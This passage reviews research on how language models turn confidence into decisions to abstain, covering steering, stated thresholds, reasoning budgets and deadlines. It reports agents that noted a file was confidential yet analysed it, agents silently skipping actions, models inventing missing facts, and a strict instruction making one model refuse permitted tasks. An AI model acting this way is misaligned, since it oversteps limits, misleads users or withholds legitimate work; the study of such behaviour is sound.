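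Wrong answers came with much longer traces. In the four models with enough data, the average log length of failed attempts was 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above that of successful ones. If the log lengths are normally distributed with equal spread, even the smallest gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, so trace length alone would be a useful warning sign on these puzzles. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 also took longer on surgery questions it got wrong, with a median of 2.5 seconds compared with 2.0 on those it got right. *How AI agents search* found mostly shorter traces behind correct answers, though the differences were generally small.

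Attempts at hard problems take longer and fail more often, so these comparisons don't show how length relates to success on the same problem. Wang therefore fitted a regression that gives every puzzle its own baseline. On the same puzzle, successful attempts by people took about 27 percent longer than failed ones, while successful attempts by models were about 21 percent shorter. In the joint analysis of people and models, the difference between the two effects was −0.66 log units (95 percent interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

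Some people gave up quickly. The median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

The people who stopped early may have been giving up on hard problems, as accumulation theory implies they should, while the language models kept going. The models weren't necessarily wrong to continue, since giving up early gains nothing if extra tokens carry no penalty. Wang points out that people weigh their chance of solving a problem against their time and effort, while training may have rewarded a model for a right answer, or even for length itself.

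Wang's data contain only one run of each model on each puzzle, so the comparison "within a puzzle" is between different models. We don't know whether one model's failed runs would be longer than its own successful runs on the same puzzle. The human data don't identify participants, so more patient people may simply have been better at the puzzles.

The pattern also changes with the task. On short vignettes that require intuitive reasoning, results resembled those for the puzzles, although the human effect was not statistically significant on its own. On a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. A joint analysis of the shared problems still found a large difference (−0.97), but each model made only five to eight errors. The claim that models persist where people give up is therefore best supported for the visual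 puzzles.

### Which parts of the theory apply to models

The answering threshold from Chow's rule applies whether or not a model accumulates evidence, because the threshold does not depend on how the model arrived at its confidence.

There is also good evidence that models can have something like a running total that changes as new information comes in. But the letter task suggests that a model sometimes has to construct this total by reasoning. A person interrupted while watching the dots still has the evidence accumulated so far, whereas a model that has to answer before recounting the letters may have only a poor impression based mostly on the last few.

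Models must have some stopping rule, since their reasoning ends even when no limit cuts it off. It is much less clear whether they stop because they have become confident enough. Trace length depends on the size of the task and on habits learned in training, and some long traces still end in failure, so a long trace does not guarantee strong evidence.

The assumption that samples are independent needs separate evidence, and there are reasons to doubt it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely hurt performance, which suggests that much of a trace may be redundant. *Beyond Semantics* found that models trained on traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct ones. The words in a trace may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful computation the model has done.

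Redundancy matters for confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose that each step of reasoning adds evidence with a mean of 0.1 in favour of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1, and that any two steps have a correlation of ρ. After *n* steps, the chance that the total favours the right answer is

$$\Phi\!\left(0.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

| Steps | Accuracy if steps are independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.1 |
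|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 62% |

If the correlation between steps is only 0.1, the last 900 steps add almost no evidence. A model that treated the steps as independent would still be more than 99 percent sure of its answer nearly every time. Drawing several answers from the same model has a similar problem if the answers share a mistake.

A steady drift is doubtful too. It might be visible in the path that a model's internal activity follows as it reasons, but Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show that length easily distorts such measurements. They measured directness, which is the distance between the start and end of the path divided by the distance travelled. A random walk of 100 equal steps ends about 10 steps from where it began, so its directness is about 0.10, and with 400 steps it falls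 to about 0.05. Harder problems at first appeared to have less direct paths because their traces were longer. After correcting for length, they found that harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. However, a direct path doesn't necessarily lead towards the right answer.

For some problems, we shouldn't expect steady progress. Suppose working out which day of the week the Lisbon earthquake fell on takes ten steps, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that finishes is right about 82 percent of the time. If a token limit stops it after nine steps, it may have no information about the day and have to guess, with a one in seven chance of being right. In a drift diffusion model with two possible answers, cutting the time by a tenth would lower accuracy only from 82 to 81 percent. We therefore need experiments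 on each task to find out how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is cut short.

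## How language models turn confidence into a decision to abstain

A model may have a good estimate of its chance of being right and still abstain on the wrong questions if it doesn't use that estimate when it decides. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence this way in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase experiment, like Kiani and Shadlen's work with monkeys, offers the option to decline only after the experimenters have measured confidence.

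### Confidence with and without the option to abstain

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, and got 63.7 percent right. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o couldn't abstain in this phase, so a decision to abstain couldn't affect the measurement.

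The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of them, answered 30.0 percent correctly and answered 13.4 percent wrongly. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how closely it matched text that a search retrieved. Their results for GPT-4o give approximately this curve, where *C* is confidence:

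$$P(\text{abstain}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.9\,(C - 0.77)}}$$

GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when it was about 77 percent sure. Its chance of declining falls gradually as its confidence rises, and on this curve is still 27 percent when it is 97 percent sure.

The 77 percent threshold depends on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and the advice that it's "better to be safe than sorry". The other models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed with this prompt abstained on 27 to 82 percent of the questions. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent.

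GPT-4o used its confidence but did not abstain very accurately. Its selective accuracy was 69.1 percent, only 5.4 points above its accuracy on all the questions. A calibrated model that strictly applied a 77 percent threshold would have been right more than 77 percent of the time when it answered. If GPT-4o's answers from the first phase are a fair guide, it would have got about 60 percent of the questions it declined right. On that assumption, it answered 47 percent of the questions it would have got right and 37 percent of those it would have got wrong, which gives a *d'* of only about 0.26.

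### Steering a model's confidence

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, for instance if unfamiliar questions lowered confidence and separately made a model decline to answer. The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the model's activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and over another 25 where the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity on new questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted the difference to lower its confidence.

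Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of the questions. Steering its confidence down as far as tested raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and steering it up as far as tested lowered abstention to 7.0 percent. Between these extremes, coverage rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, but selective accuracy fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. The extra answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the answers Gemma gave at the lowest confidence setting.

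Steering could have changed Gemma's confidence or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. To separate the two, Kumaran and colleagues fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with it. If Gemma became less likely to abstain at the same confidence, they counted this as a change in the rule. They attributed 67 percent of steering's effect to confidence and 26 percent to the decision rule.

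The 67 percent figure depends on an unusual definition of confidence, based on how far probability moved from the abstention option to the best of the four answers. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. Part of the link between "confidence" and abstention is therefore true by construction. The experiment clearly shows that this internal activity controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma's estimate of being right controls abstention separately from its general tendency to abstain.

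### Telling higher confidence from a lower threshold

Separating a model's confidence from its threshold for answering is useful for studying user pressure, because a change in either can cause the same fall in abstention. On GPT-4o's curve, a model that is 60 percent confident abstains 70 percent of the time. If a user insists on an answer and the rate falls to 40 percent, the user's message may have raised the model's confidence from 60 to 85 percent or lowered the threshold from 77 to 52 percent. If only the threshold fell, the model could still report a 60 percent chance that its answer is right, whereas if its confidence rose, it would report 85 percent.

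To find out how user pressure changed a model's decisions to abstain, an experimenter can measure confidence with the user's message present but no option to abstain, and then add the option. If confidence has changed but the new results lie on the curve that related confidence to abstention without pressure, the pressure acted through confidence. If the curve has moved sideways, the threshold has changed. If it has become flatter, confidence has less influence on the decision. Dong and colleagues fit a similar curve in FlipAct, their test of when models act. FlipAct gives each question an evidence score, so that the slope of the curve corresponds to *d'* and the point where it crosses 50 percent corresponds to the criterion.

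The experimenter should measure confidence in more than one way. Kumaran and colleagues also asked four models to rate in words how likely their answers were to be right. These ratings were worse than the rescaled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But each measure helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other, so pressure might change only one of them.

Output probabilities are also harder to use with reasoning models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which put reasoning models through similar phases, reports that on two of its datasets the leading option's probability averaged above 0.99 when 95 percent of the reasoning was complete. When nearly every answer has a probability close to 1, the probabilities vary too little to be much help in predicting abstention.

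### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than *T* percent confident, and varied *T* from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as *T* rose, but it was much too cautious. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

$$T = 1.8\,C - 97.6$$

with *C* now in percent. At 80 percent confidence, this gives a *T* of 46. If you told GPT-4o to answer whenever it was more than 60 percent sure, it would abstain more often than not when it was 80 percent sure. Raising *T* from 10 to 75 raised the confidence it needed from about 60 to 96 percent. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the number, but not applying it as instructed.

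With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until *T* reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and for Gemma's results in this phase they used the one that produced the most abstention when *T* was 100.

Moon tested the effect of wording more directly by giving short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He stated the scoring rule in the words that Kalai and colleagues propose, and in some conditions he added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which these models and two larger ones abstained.

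| Models | Extra line | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the small models' average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, but the models had little room to abstain more because they already declined 93 percent of the questions at 0.5. Without the line they had plenty of room, yet the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

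Some models also made inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Without the extra line, up to 40 percent of a single model's questions were affected. A model that followed the rule and kept the same beliefs would never do this, although the stated threshold might change what a model believes.

The small models may have had no usable estimate of their chances. To check, Moon showed them their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037. They averaged 0.18 when he removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. Being able to compare two stated numbers is evidently not enough for a model to follow a threshold, because Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers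 present, but its abstention changed little when it had to supply the probability itself, as the table shows.

Moon also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold. It then abstained on 99 percent of questions at 0.75, a threshold absent from its training. A user in a hurry might well ask for a short reply, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93 percent of the questions.

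These results fit with *I-CALM* (2026), which Moon discusses. That paper found that rewarding abstention affects a model's willingness to answer far more than penalising errors does. In Moon's experiments, raising the threshold also raised the reward for abstaining, but this had almost no effect. He suggests that models may respond to whether abstention earns a reward, but not to how large the reward is.

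### What model size may explain

Larger models seem to respond better to stated thresholds. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to Moon, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than if they had declined every question. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore below the threshold, so they still answered too many. Moon's small models also scored lower than if they had always abstained on a similar set of questions, and none of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

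Model size is plausibly part of the explanation. When Moon supplied the probability, the larger model responded more to the threshold in three model families. But the table shows that OLMo 3.1 32B's abstention rate barely changed, and Gemma 3 27B needed a specially chosen prompt. The four frontier models were also trained differently from the small ones, and all of them reason before they answer. Kalai and colleagues say their comparison of models was not controlled.

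The studies also used different prompts and question formats. Kumaran and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and told them to estimate their confidence silently before comparing it with the threshold. Moon asked for short written answers and did not tell models to estimate their confidence first. We would need to test several sizes of one model family with the same prompt and questions to know how much size matters.

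### When an extra option attracts abstentions

If one line about abstaining can change the rate so much, some abstentions may have little to do with uncertainty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three models chose it 34.5 percent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The models rarely chose "Unknown" when it was added to ordinary four-option questions.

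Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by only 6.2 points at most, and one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" to stand for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the declined puzzles again, the models got about 66 percent of them right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these puzzles and abstained because of the prompt.

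A model can get about 66 percent of the puzzles right without knowing most of the answers, by knowing a third of them and guessing the rest with even odds. When the models had the option to abstain, they were right on about 91 percent of the puzzles they answered, so they mostly declined harder ones. Declining puzzles with a 66 percent chance of success is the right decision if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, but a mistake if a wrong answer loses only one.

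The models' explanations are better evidence of a problem. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6 percent of cases was that nobody could answer the puzzle, although every puzzle had a definite answer. According to a separate classifier, about 41 percent of the reasoning traces behind these abstentions had reached the right answer. However, "Unknown" can also be an answer in logic, meaning that the premises don't settle the question, and it is the correct answer to other puzzles in both collections. Some of the responses counted as abstentions may therefore have been wrong answers.

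### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

A model can also make the opposite error and answer despite having signs that it should abstain. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models unsolvable mathematics problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The weakest model did so on 17 percent of the problems and the strongest on 54 percent. Otherwise, the models either invented what was missing or reasoned until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

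To see whether the models had noticed the flaw, Liu, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model ran out of tokens, it had correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. The models could also often explain the flaw when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that wording revealed that there was a flaw. As a less leading test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80 percent accuracy.

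A classifier can find information that a model does not use, so this does not prove that the models had detected the flaws. But Liu, Liu and colleagues were able to use the information. They monitored the internal signal during reasoning and encouraged the model to abstain when the signal indicated a flaw. In the weakest model, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17 to 61 percent, while accuracy on solvable ones fell by only about a point. When models had failed to abstain, they had given "I don't know" a lower probability during their reasoning. This fits the idea that they had some evidence of a flaw, but not enough to reach their threshold for abstaining.

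Agents that use tools show the same pattern. *AgentAbstain* tests 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one calling for action and the other for restraint. In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only in a tool's output. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received that information and carried on. GPT-5.4, for example, read that a file was confidential and under embargo, stated this in its output, and then wrote an analysis of the file anyway.

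However, agents can receive information without understanding it. In another task, location records put a pedestrian at two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined recognised that this was impossible. The 74 percent figure therefore includes both agents that recognised a problem and ignored it and agents that missed it.

Models differ in how well they recognise when to stop and in how readily they act, which signal-detection analysis measures separately as *d'* and the criterion. *AgentAbstain* found *d'* values from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar *d'* values, 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 acted more readily, with a criterion of 0.47 compared with Claude's 0.01. In this study a positive criterion means a lean towards acting, the reverse of the sign used earlier for answering.

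The same study also tried to correct the models with a strict instruction to check each request and refuse if any check failed.

| Model | Strict instruction | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both tasks right | *d'* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 92% | 44% | 40% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 85% | 75% | 63% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 87% | 43% | 37% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
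| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 88% | 67% | 58% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76% | 79% | 59% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56% | 93% | 51% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

The instruction made every model more inclined to abstain. This helped the two models that had acted too readily, and their *d'* also rose, perhaps because the instruction listed the kinds of problem to look for. Claude's criterion was already nearly neutral, so the instruction made it refuse many tasks it should have carried out, and its *d'* hardly changed. Its abstention on tasks that called for restraint rose from 79 to 93 percent, which would make the instruction look helpful if considered alone.

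### How later training changes confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it first to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then to produce replies that people or other models prefer (preference training). Moon compared these two stages in his four small models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points after preference training, while accuracy hardly changed.

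With a fixed threshold, the overconfidence added by preference training would make a model answer more often. For example, a model might report 77 percent confidence in an answer that has a 68 percent chance of being right, which would put it above a threshold of 75 percent. But the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones changed little, with AUROC moving by less than 0.02 in either direction. Rescaling the probabilities also removed most of the added overconfidence, so preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

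Despite this added overconfidence, the models' scores under the stated rule improved after preference training in all four cases, so something else in the training must have affected their decisions about when to answer. The comparison is observational and covers four related training recipes, so we can't generalize from it to all preference training.

The criterion can also change between generations of a model. *AgentAbstain* found that *d'* barely changed from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, going from 1.27 to 1.32, but the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at recognising when to stop, but more inclined to act. We would expect this if its training had rewarded completing tasks, though the study did not examine the training.

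### What an abstention rate can show

An abstention rate depends on what the experimenter counts as abstaining. A grader that judged the meaning of the whole reply counted 20 percent of replies from one of Moon's reasoning models as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1 percent. Agents add another difficulty because they may skip a risky action without telling the user. This happened in 17.8 percent of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for restraint, and the benchmark counts it as a failure.

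A model that abstains often and is usually right when it answers may still be withholding many correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, Moon's small models answered only 7 percent of questions and got 82 percent of those right. Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model. He asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, rescaled the probability using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above 0.5. This kept answers to 46 percent of the questions, and 71 percent of those were right. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, the outside threshold scored about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the models' own decisions.

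The external threshold also has a weakness, because it needs suitable questions for rescaling the probabilities. When Moon rescaled them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set about more obscure subjects, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question. Controlling how often a model abstains doesn't guarantee that it abstains on the right questions.

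Moon recommends that researchers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. Knowing which questions it answers matters most when interpreting the effects of pressure, because a fall in abstention is not always harmful. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and an abstention earns none. If a user's insistence cuts the abstention rate from 60 to 20 percent and 80 percent of the extra answers are right, the model gains 0.08 points per question because it had been too cautious, but if only 60 percent are right, it loses 0.24 points per question.

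## What shorter and longer reasoning do to confidence and abstention

A model that keeps its answering threshold fixed should answer fewer questions when it has less time to reason, as the drift diffusion example with a shrinking budget showed. To test this on language models, an experimenter has to vary the budget on questions that the models could answer with enough reasoning, and either let them abstain or measure their confidence and apply a threshold. Few experiments do this, and many record only accuracy. Researchers also shorten the reasoning in several ways, which may not all affect abstention in the same way.

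### Four ways to shorten reasoning

Suppose you want a model to use fewer tokens to work out which day of the week the Lisbon earthquake fell on. A hard cap ends its output after 256 tokens, even if it is halfway through the calendar count, so you may get no answer. You could instead stop the reasoning at 256 tokens, insert the marker that normally ends it, and force the model to name a day from what it has worked out so far. A low effort setting makes the model reason less on average but lets it finish on its own. Or you could change only the prompt, by writing that you are in a hurry.

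Many developers let users request a reasoning budget in tokens, but models may not keep to it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested reasoning models from four families at four requested budgets and recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used.

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
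| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its budget but used far fewer tokens than the larger budgets allowed. GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, so the three positive budgets had the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a budget of zero, and R1 exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79 percent of calls. A study that reports only the requested budget may therefore have compared nearly equal amounts of reasoning.

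### Hard caps and missing answers

Hard token caps can reduce accuracy a lot. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested models on simple tasks such as sorting and adding numbers. A cap of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of reasoning models from 72 to 44 percent. The Qwen3 models in this test normally write about 3,000 tokens per problem, so the cap probably cut off many replies before the answer.

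*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found more direct signs of this. Raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none, because the models had room to finish. In a separate comparison on 1,319 items, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and made one worse. *RCCM* (2026) kept the cap the same but reserved its last 128 tokens for a forced answer. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, this rescued 13 of 60 questions for a Phi model. It made no detectable difference at 4,096 tokens, or for a Qwen model at either cap.

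Some of the loss under a hard cap therefore occurs because the model runs out of room to write its answer, rather than because it has less evidence. None of these experiments measures abstention, and a missing answer is easy to mistake for an abstention. If a grader counts unfinished replies as abstentions, coverage falls as the budget shrinks, as it should, but which questions go unanswered depends on the cap and not on the model's confidence.

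### Forced answers and a fixed threshold

Jurayj and colleagues forced the models to answer at every reasoning budget so that no answers would be missing. They gave two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 reasoning tokens in steps of 100. If a model tried to stop early, they ignored the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they inserted the marker and took the model's answer.

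Jurayj and colleagues measured confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If a model wrote 204 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, its confidence would be 0.68. Every answer in this dataset is a three-digit number with the same number of tokens, so the measure needs no adjustment for length. They then applied thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95 and counted any answer with confidence at or below the threshold as an abstention.

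With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and their accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered nothing at the smallest budgets and more questions as the budget grew. The accuracy of those answers sometimes fell as the budget grew, because less certain answers now passed the threshold. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence in its correct answers also rose with the budget, even as it got more problems right.

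The result can therefore improve even when selective accuracy falls. The invented example below scores 30 problems with the three penalties for wrong answers that Jurayj and colleagues used.

| Budget | Answered | Right | Selective accuracy | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 5 | 83% | 5 | 4 | −15 |
| Long | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 | 10 | −85 |

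With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model scores more than twice as high on the longer budget, although its answers are less accurate. With a penalty of 20, it should answer only if it is more than 95 percent sure, and it would have scored higher at both budgets by abstaining.

In the experiment, a confidence threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores when each error lost one point. R1 and s1 did about equally well when they had to answer everything, but with the threshold R1 scored much better at large budgets, so its confidence must have been more useful for choosing which answers to give. Jurayj and colleagues do not claim that 0.95 is the best threshold. If the confidence were calibrated, the best threshold for this penalty would be 0.5.

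Coverage fell with the reasoning budget, as it should, which shows that confidence fell appropriately with shorter reasoning on these problems. The result doesn't show that a model would use this confidence to abstain, because the experimenters applied the threshold and the models could not lower it. The test is also small. When a model answers only five problems, one mistake lowers its selective accuracy by 20 percentage points.

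Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on the 2025 AIME with three models. They generated each reasoning trace 64 times and forced an answer after every 1,000 tokens, up to 32,000. They measured confidence as the lowest probability of any token in the answer. Average confidence started between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose towards 1, and it kept rising after accuracy had levelled off.

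A fixed confidence threshold becomes less reliable at long reasoning budgets. With a threshold of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored best after 11,000 tokens, with 6.91 points out of a possible 30, but had fallen to −0.78 by the end of the budget. Its scores under different penalties imply that it had answered about 17 problems after 11,000 to 12,000 tokens, about 70 percent of them correctly, and nearly 29 by the end, 49 percent of them correctly. Part of the late decline may come from the procedure, because when the budget ran out, Nogueira and colleagues kept some answers that had never reached the threshold. But even 70 percent is far below the accuracy of at least 99 percent that a 0.99 threshold should give.

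Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost less. Its score fell from 18.03 points after 20,000 tokens to 17.33 at the end, when answering everything would have scored only 14.34. Coverage again grew with the budget, which agrees with the results of Jurayj and colleagues. These results also suggest that a developer who sets a threshold on token probabilities may have to raise or recalibrate it for longer reasoning.

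### Lower effort settings

The effect of a low effort setting on accuracy depends on whether the problem needs the extra reasoning. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained nothing from higher effort on the simple arithmetic that Srivastava and colleagues tested. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on much longer problems about which items are in front of or behind others, each in two equivalent versions. At medium and high effort, the model's results stayed nearly perfect up to a problem size of 1,024. At low effort, its consistency between versions fell to 78 percent at that size. At a size of 2,048, even with high effort, its accuracy was 94 percent on one version and 65 percent on the other.

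*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that the highest reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of difficult science questions and for GPT-5.2 on a programming test. Neither comparison measures abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention at different effort settings of OpenAI's o1 and found mixed results, but they could not see how the setting worked inside OpenAI's system.

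### Deadlines that only appear in the prompt

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the sentence, replies were on average 10.6 percent shorter on commonsense questions, 8.4 percent shorter on school mathematics and 5.5 percent shorter on difficult science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and rose for five of the six models on the hardest.

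Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency led the models to reason more efficiently. This may explain part of the gain, but one of the largest improvements, from 33.8 to 38.0 percent, came from a model that used only 0.8 percent fewer tokens.

Even an ideal model would barely change its abstention rate after such small cuts. In the drift diffusion example, 10 percent less time lowers coverage from 73 to 71 percent. A prompt that mentions a hurry is therefore a poor way to study shorter reasoning, though it would be a good way to test whether urgency lowers the answering threshold, since such a small loss of evidence could hardly explain a large rise in coverage. Wang and colleagues did not measure abstention or confidence.

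Other models do not shorten their reasoning even when a delay would be disastrous. *MortalMATH* (2026) placed math problems in emergencies such as a failed parachute, and reasoning models often still took 10 to 15 seconds to reply. A deadline may have more effect when the model can see time running out. In a game by Wang and colleagues, a model must reach a bomb on a grid, and every 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds off the clock. Two of the four models, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote less per move as the time ran down, while Qwen-2.5-72B changed little.

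*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) compared prompts that stated the actual deadline with prompts that allowed 60 seconds. Stating the actual deadline changed the value of the decisions delivered on time by at most 0.02 points, although the intervals allow for effects of almost 0.05. The paper also cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which reasoning models under time pressure sometimes stopped reasoning and answered wrongly. None of these experiments shows whether stating a deadline makes a model abstain more or less on questions it is unsure of.

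### Deadlines that a system enforces

Barazandeh and colleagues' main experiments used real deadlines. A model reads simulated laboratory measurements and decides whether to accept or reject a sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. Rejecting counts as abstaining, and under Chow's rule the model should therefore accept when it is more than 50 percent sure the sample is good. If the reply comes too late, the system rejects the sample automatically.

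In one study, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 1,200 such questions with and without thinking, and Barazandeh and colleagues then checked which replies would have met various deadlines. At 2.1 seconds, 45 percent of the thinking replies were on time. Someone who knew only this and the average value of a thinking reply, 0.161 points more than rejecting, would expect thinking to deliver

$$0.4525 \times 0.1605 = 0.073$$

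points per decision. It delivered only 0.023, because the replies that arrived on time were worth 0.051 points on average and the late ones 0.251. Of the replies on time, 96 percent had used no thinking tokens at all, while the late ones had used a median of 225. The deadline had removed most of the replies that involved any reasoning.

The late replies were not necessarily more accurate. A reply of "reject", even if right, has the same result as the automatic rejection after a missed deadline, so only acceptances can add value. When Barazandeh and colleagues changed the default to accepting the sample, the usual estimate understated the advantage of thinking at four and six seconds instead of overstating it. The loss from a missed deadline therefore depends on the default action.

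The automatic rejections lower coverage under a tight deadline, but they depend only on how long a reply takes, and a slow reply isn't always a doubtful one. A timeout therefore can't replace a confidence threshold. On the visual puzzles described earlier, models' failed attempts had much longer traces than their successful ones, so a deadline would remove mostly wrong answers. In the laboratory task, however, the deadline removed the most useful answers.

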